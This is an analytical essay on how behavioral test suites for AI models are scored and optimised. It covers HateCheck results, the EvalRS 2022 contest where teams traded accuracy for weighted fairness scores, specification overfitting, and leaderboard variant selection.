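High scores leave less room for such reversals, but the average may still hide differences that matter to a buyer. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four current language models on HateCheck and weighted the two labels equally. Scores ranged only from 95.3% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash to 96.6% for DeepSeek Flash. But changing only the group named in hateful templates changed DeepSeek's answer on 6.2% of these templates and MiniMax's on 0.9%, so a buyer who cares most about equal treatment would rank MiniMax above DeepSeek.

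Another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Women are one of seven groups, so the gap adds only about 1.2 points to its overall miss rate on those templates.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Research can settle some arguments over weights by measuring how common hateful posts are, how accurate a filter is on a random sample of them, and whether two tests rank models in the same way. It cannot settle how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one threat left online, or whether better overall accuracy can make up for weaker protection of women. People may also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Wang and Song found that all four of their models failed the same cases 9.5 times as often as expected by chance, and that these failures were concentrated on abuse of individuals.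 HateCheck counts such abuse as harmless unless it attacks someone as a member of a protected group, while the models apply a broader definition of hate speech. A platform that wants to remove all personal abuse would have good reason to drop that functionality from its score.

Factual and moral inputs can be hard to tell apart once they are combined in a single weight. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of those from Kenya were hateful. Suppose a company in India and one in Kenya agree that missing a hateful post is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and that HateCheck's accuracies hold in both countries. By the formula above, the Indian company should choose B-D, because its c·π/(1 − π) is about 1.7, and the Kenyan company should choose B-F, because its value is 0.2.

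## What happens when developers optimise for a behavioral score

The comparisons of weighting rules all held the models fixed, but in practice developers change their models when they know which tests count and how much. Critics of scoring fear that a diagnostic suite will then become another benchmark that developers learn to beat.

Suppose a sentiment model fails most sentences from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Its developer could train it on many forms of negation, or on 5,000 sentences generated from that one template. Either could bring the pass rate close to 100%, and the second takes an afternoon. A customer who sees only the score can't tell which the developer did. A developer can also optimize for the suite without training on test cases, by building 20 versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score.

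### The EvalRS contest

EvalRS 2022 was a contest for song recommender systems, with more than 150 participants in 50 teams. It is unusually well documented because the organizers published a post-mortem and several teams described how they had raised their scores.

The design described in *EvalRS* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used data from about 120,000 users of the music site Last.fm and about 820,000 songs. The organizers' program hid one song from each sampled user's listening history, and the system had to recommend 100 songs to that user. The hit rate is the share of users for whom the hidden song was among the 100. A second accuracy measure gave more credit if the song was near the top of the list.

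Five fairness tests divided the results by the user's gender, country or amount of listening, or by the popularity of the song or artist. Each measured how far the groups' miss rates were from the overall miss rate, with a minus sign so that higher was better. Two behavioral tests measured how similar a wrong recommendation was to the hidden song and how varied the recommendations were. All nine tests were graded metrics with no pass mark, so a team could always give up a little on one to gain a little on another.

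In the first phase, the score was the plain average of the tests, and its purpose was to find out how hard each one was. In the second phase, which alone counted for the prizes, the organizers rescaled each result:

rescaled result = (m − b) / (t − b)

Here m is the entry's result, b is the result of a baseline system the organizers supplied, and t is the best result from the first phase. The organizers then took a weighted mean that gave somewhat more weight to fairness and behavior than to accuracy. Entries with a hit rate below a minimum scored zero.

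*Item-based Variational Auto-encoder for Fair Music Recommendation* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2022) describes the entry that the organizers call the winner. The team reconstructed the second-phase weights, found "an enormous gap" between the weights of the artist popularity test and the hit rate, and so concentrated on artist popularity. The table compares their best first-phase model with their final entry. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and smaller gaps are fairer.

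| | First-phase model | Final entry | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 21.2% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Gap by artist popularity | 2.16 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Gap by song popularity | 5.29 | 0.23 | 1.11 |
| Gap by user activity | 2.87 | 0.29 | 2.24 |

The winning system found the hidden song for about one user in 62, less than half as often as the baseline. Park and colleagues split the songs into four groups by popularity, and the system's hit rates were nearly equal across the groups because they were all low. Their first-phase model had hit rates from 10.5% to 22.3%, while the winning system, their final entry, had hit rates from 1.3% to 1.8%.

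They also adapted the list to the similarity test, which scored only the first song. They took that song from a different model because that model did well on this test, and took the other 99 from their main system.

Liu (2022), in *Diversity enhancement for collaborative filtering recommendation*, reports a similar trade. When the system used a user's whole listening history, typically a few hundred songs, it had a hit rate of 3.3% and a score of −3.75. When it used only eight songs per user, the hit rate fell to 1.5% and the score rose to 1.40. Reordering the recommendations for variety then raised the score to 1.70. (Liu also reports winning first place, with a higher score than the 1.55 that Park and colleagues give for their entry.)

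### What went wrong with the score

In their post-mortem, *E Pluribus Unum* (Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023), the organizers consider the scoring the contest's main weakness, because the rescaling depended on just two systems, the baseline and the best first-phase entry. These two systems differed far less on the user activity test than in hit rate, so a small gain in fairness on that test counted as much as a gain in hit rate 44.4 times as large.

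Between Park and colleagues' two models, the user activity gap shrank by 2.58 points and the hit rate fell by 19.6. The rate of 44.4 points of hit rate for each point of gap was so generous that the smaller gap would have made up for a loss of 115 points, which is more than the whole hit rate scale.

To find a more reasonable rate, Chia and colleagues looked at the entries that no other entry beat on both measures. Among these, a gain of one point in fairness went with a loss of about 7.9 points in hit rate. By that standard, they estimate that the user activity test had 14 times the weight of the hit rate, "much more than we had intended". The rescaling alone accounts for a factor of about 5.6 (44.4 divided by 7.9), and the rest presumably came from the extra weight the organizers deliberately gave fairness.

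They also found that many entries had hit rates slightly above the minimum. The median hit rate was 1.75%. They call this an unintentional "gaming" of the leaderboard.

The clustering alone doesn't prove that. Low hit rates could mean that the task was hard, or that teams had too little computing time, since every entry had to finish within 90 minutes on a specified machine. But Park and colleagues had already reached 21.2% in the first phase, which shows that much higher hit rates were possible. Making recommendations fairer often lowers accuracy, which could also explain the low hit rates, but the size of the loss varies. In a table in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), one way of reordering a recommender's results lowers its hit rate from 76.5% to 74.2% and more than doubles a fairness index, from 0.042 to 0.101. Another lowers the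 hit rate to 58.1% and raises the same index only to 0.094.

The accounts by Park and colleagues and by Liu are better evidence than the median because both describe changes that lowered accuracy and raised the score. Park and colleagues also say they chose their target because of its weight. To judge the other teams, we would need to check whether their hit rates also fell between the phases. Du, Wang and Peng report in *music recommendation with a GPU-free customizable-driven framework* that the final leaderboard had 17 teams, so anyone with the submissions could do this quickly.

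Even where teams did optimise for the weights, "gaming" is a harsh word for it, because the organisers had told them to use the second phase to optimise their models "as much as possible for the leaderboard". The teams followed the rules, and high scores went to systems that few listeners would want.

### The organizers' repair

Chia and colleagues propose converting every test into units of hit rate before anyone chooses weights. For each test, they draw a straight line through the entries that no other entry beats on both that test and the hit rate. The line gives E(f), the hit rate to expect from a good system with a fairness result of f. A system with hit rate h then scores

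(1 − w)·h − w·E(f)

and the total is the sum over all the tests. The organizers set w, the importance of the test compared with accuracy, and update the line as new entries arrive. A test no longer gains extra weight just because the baseline and the best first-phase entry had similar results on it.

The repair makes the weight explicit, but someone can still choose it badly. If hit rate and fairness count equally (w = 0.5) and only the user activity test is used, Park and colleagues' final entry would still score slightly higher (by about 0.0045) than their first-phase model. The 2.58-point fairness gain now counts as much as 20.5 points of hit rate, which is almost exactly how much hit rate the final entry lost. The first-phase model scores higher only if w is below about 0.49.

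A system that never finds the hidden song has the same miss rate in every group, so it is perfectly fair on these tests. No other entry can beat it on fairness, so it is among the entries that define the line. Chia and colleagues report that many entries that scored zero under the old rules for missing the minimum hit rate rank high under the new ones. They treat this as a reason to drop the minimum, but it could equally be a reason to keep one and set it much higher, for example at the baseline's 3.6%.

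They acknowledge that the true relation may not be linear, and that the method ignores how the fairness and behavioral tests affect each other. Park and colleagues suggest changing the fairness test itself by dividing the gap by the hit rate, because a one-point gap is minor for a system with a hit rate of 20% but large for one with 2%. By this measure, their first-phase model was fairer to artists than the entry that won. The winning entry was still fairer across songs of different popularity, so low accuracy doesn't explain all of its gain.

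### How often researchers optimize the added metric

A single contest with a faulty formula is weak evidence of how common the problem is. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) looked for it in published research. They define specification overfitting as a system improving on an added metric, such as a fairness measure or a test suite, while getting worse at its main task or on other such metrics. They searched the major AI conferences and journals from 2018 to mid-2023, kept the most cited papers for each year and field, and read 74 closely.

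Sixty-two of the 74 tried to improve the added metric as well as measure it, and 35 of those optimized it directly, for instance by training on examples of the kind used in the test. Forty-six of the 62 improved the metric. Forty-eight of the 74 reported enough other results to reveal at least some side effects. Fifty-nine of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use the results, and only one gave advice that Roth and colleagues considered concrete.

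These counts show that using a test as a target is normal practice, and that test designers seldom say whether their tests should be used this way. The counts cover what researchers checked, not how often a system got worse, and the most cited papers may be more careful than the rest.

Roth and colleagues expect the pressure to grow because of the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it meets the corresponding technical standard. This gives companies a legal as well as a commercial reason to raise their score on a particular metric. Roth and colleagues point out that the Act rests on two implicit assumptions, that such a metric is accurate and that changing a system to satisfy it does no harm elsewhere. Park and colleagues' final entry is a counterexample to the second assumption.

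### How HateCheck became a headline figure

Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck for diagnosis and warned against claiming too much from good results. In the same year, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning from the Worst* to show that their training method worked. They paid annotators to write posts that would fool a hate speech model, retrained the model on those posts, and repeated this over four rounds, collecting about 41,000 posts. They report in their introduction that accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%.

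The researchers repeat that HateCheck has only negative predictive power. They also warn that the suite may not be an independent check, because in the second round they gave annotators a list of 22 known weaknesses to exploit, many of them similar to the ones HateCheck tests. They found 21 posts that matched HateCheck cases except for capital letters and punctuation. That is less than 0.6% of the suite, so copying can't explain much of the rise, though training on the same kinds of weakness might explain a good deal of it.

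Their other results help separate the two. The table shows the HateCheck accuracy of three of their models, along with F1 scores (out of 100) on posts from later rounds. None of the three had trained on fourth-round posts. The second model's 84% is calculated from its published results of 91% on hateful cases and 67% on harmless ones.

| Model | HateCheck | Round 2 posts | Round 3 posts | Round 4 posts |
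|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Second | about 84% | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Fourth | 95% | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

From the first model to the second, accuracy on HateCheck rose by about 24 points, but it did not improve on the fourth-round posts and fell slightly on the third-round posts. The second model was more likely to label text hateful, which raises accuracy on a suite where most cases are hateful. From the second model to the fourth, accuracy rose by only 11 points on HateCheck but by 15 on the fourth-round posts. Most of the gain on HateCheck came from the step that helped least on the newest posts. Vidgen and colleagues did build a much better model, but the rise from 60% to 95% on HateCheck is a poor guide to when it improved or by how much. Annotators in the fourth round could still fool the model with 27.7% of their posts.

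Later papers have gone further in treating HateCheck as an ordinary benchmark. *Hatevolution* (2025) gives each language model one F1 score on HateCheck, such as 0.71 for FLAN-Alpaca-large and 0.61 for mT0-large, alongside its scores on three other datasets. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) selects OpenAI's moderation tool partly because it did best on HateModerate, a benchmark that pools HateCheck with several other datasets. The pooled score doesn't show how the tool handles negation or reclaimed slurs, though the study then checked the tool against its own labeled data. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a similar suite for Southeast Asian languages, tests models both as released and after further training on hate speech data.

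A single score per model is enough for some purposes, such as comparing how different benchmarks rank models. *Hatevolution* made this comparison and found positive correlations between the rankings on HateCheck and on the other datasets, which is some evidence that the HateCheck total measures more than skill at HateCheck.

### Recent evidence from public leaderboards

The clearest recent evidence that developers optimise for public tests comes from general leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports its own experiment with model variants entered on the leaderboard and concludes that this practice raises scores. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 in this way before one release.

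Picking the variant with the highest score raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. The best of 27 results with independent random errors will be about two standard errors too high on average. For example, if 27 models would each pass 92% of cases in the long run, the best score on a suite of 1,000 independent cases would be about 93.7%. The real effect is usually smaller, because variants of one model tend to fail the same cases.

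A point or two matters when competitors' scores are close. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, only three of 394 leads over the next model were statistically significant, even without correcting for hidden variants. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how much luck had raised the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. The estimate was more than one point on seven benchmarks and reached 3.86 points on a set of 50 instruction-following tasks. On 12 of the 14, the study could not distinguish the leading model from at least one rival.

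These studies are about choosing among models, and none shows that a developer trained on a behavioral suite. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that giving each model one score encourages models that memorise the quirks of a test. They also report that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when the wording changes. Tuning to the test could cause these failures, but so could the ordinary sensitivity to wording described earlier.

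Some evidence suggests that language models have not memorized HateCheck. The suite has been public for years, so current models may well have been trained on its sentences. But the four models that Wang and Song tested made many of the same errors on abuse of individuals, and a model that had memorized the suite's labels would have passed those cases.

### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping the test cases secret prevents developers from training on them, but developers who see the scores can still use them to choose among versions, as they did on Chatbot Arena. Secrecy also doesn't help if the scoring formula is flawed. The EvalRS program chose the hidden songs at random, so no team could have learned the answers in advance, but low-accuracy systems still won.

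When a test is private, outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on models for tabular data, uses public benchmarks that independent groups maintain and also the developer's own private benchmarks, which the developer runs and which have no public leaderboard. A developer can tune a model to its own private test as easily as to a public one, and nobody else can check. A private test is more convincing when an independent body holds the cases and limits how often each company may submit.

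Testers can also keep writing new cases, as Vidgen and colleagues did. *HateBench* (2025) shows why a fixed test becomes outdated. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the harmless texts written by the language model GPT-3.5, but only 46.3% of those written by GPT-4. However, adding new cases means that this year's score can't be compared with last year's unless someone reruns the old systems, and a commercial filter may have changed in the meantime. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a replication, notes that nobody outside Google can be sure whether Perspective has changed. It partly addresses the problem by running every filter on both the original texts and new ones.

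### Holding out whole tests

Testing a model on new cases of a functionality already used in development doesn't show whether it has improved on anything else. Roth and colleagues recommend hiding some of the metrics themselves during development. BELUGA does this with functionalities, and its reading comprehension model did far worse on the ones left out of training.

EvalRS could have used held-out tests with little extra work, because every team had to contribute at least one new test. The one that won the organizers' prize measures whether the variety of artists in a user's recommendations matches the variety in that user's listening. The organizers could have scored each entry on a selection of the other teams' tests, which its developers would not have seen. A system that had given up nearly all its accuracy to do well on nine known metrics might have done badly on these tests. It might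 also have done well, since any test based on differences in miss rates would have the same weakness. Held-out tests therefore have to differ in design from the published ones, and they lose their value once developers have seen enough results to work out what they are.

### Reporting without a ranking

Some test designers publish results for each test and provide no total. HateCheck's designers did this, and GLUE's designers said that their diagnostic set was not a benchmark. Without an official score, developers have less to gain from exploiting a formula. But anyone can average the separate results, as happened with HateCheck, and a developer can still train on each test in turn. Publishing separate results mainly helps readers, who can see, for example, that a model that appears fair has a hit rate of only 1.6%.

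### The argument that optimizing is improvement

Defenders of scores can object that optimizing for a test suite isn't misuse in itself, because developers test a model in order to fix it, and a fixed model passes more tests. A filter that stops deleting posts in which people condemn hate speech has improved, whatever the developer's motive. Röttger and colleagues themselves suggest that developers collect or write training examples that resemble the HateCheck cases their model failed, though they warn that the new data may introduce other biases.

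This argument is good when the easiest way to raise the score is to acquire the behavior, which depends on the suite. Pairing each harmless case with a similar hateful one makes it hard for a model to score well by giving everything the same label. Varied wording makes it harder for the model to learn a sentence pattern instead of the skill. Templates weaken a suite because a model easily learns to classify many sentences that differ only in the group they name. Vidgen and colleagues banned their annotators from using templates after the second round for this reason. Most of HateCheck's cases came from templates of this sort.

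The argument also applies only to what the suite tests. Park and colleagues did improve what the fairness tests measured, but they reduced accuracy, which had too little weight in the score. In many suites, the score would not include the damaged ability at all.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

If optimizing for a public suite improves models, they should also get better on comparable cases that developers have never seen, whereas if it is gaming, the gains should be largely confined to the published cases.

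Designers could test whether publishing a suite raises scores on it by dividing its templates at random into two halves and publishing one. An independent body would keep the other half and run both on models released before and after publication. The older models' scores would show how much the two halves differ in difficulty. If the newer models do better on the public half by more than that difference, publication is the likely reason.

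A suite the size of HateCheck would be large enough to detect a moderate effect. Each half of its 460 original templates would produce about 1,750 cases, equivalent to roughly 400 independent cases if the correlation within templates is 0.5. At a pass rate of 95%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points between the halves.

The secret half of the suite would have the same authors and cover the same functionalities as the public half, so a model could do well on both without having improved elsewhere. Researchers would therefore also need tests of unannounced functionalities and a random sample of human-labeled real posts. They could give two teams the same model and budget, but show the suite to only one. If that team's model made fewer errors on the real posts than the other team's, the suite would have been worth optimizing for, even if its pass rate had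 risen by far more than the errors had fallen.
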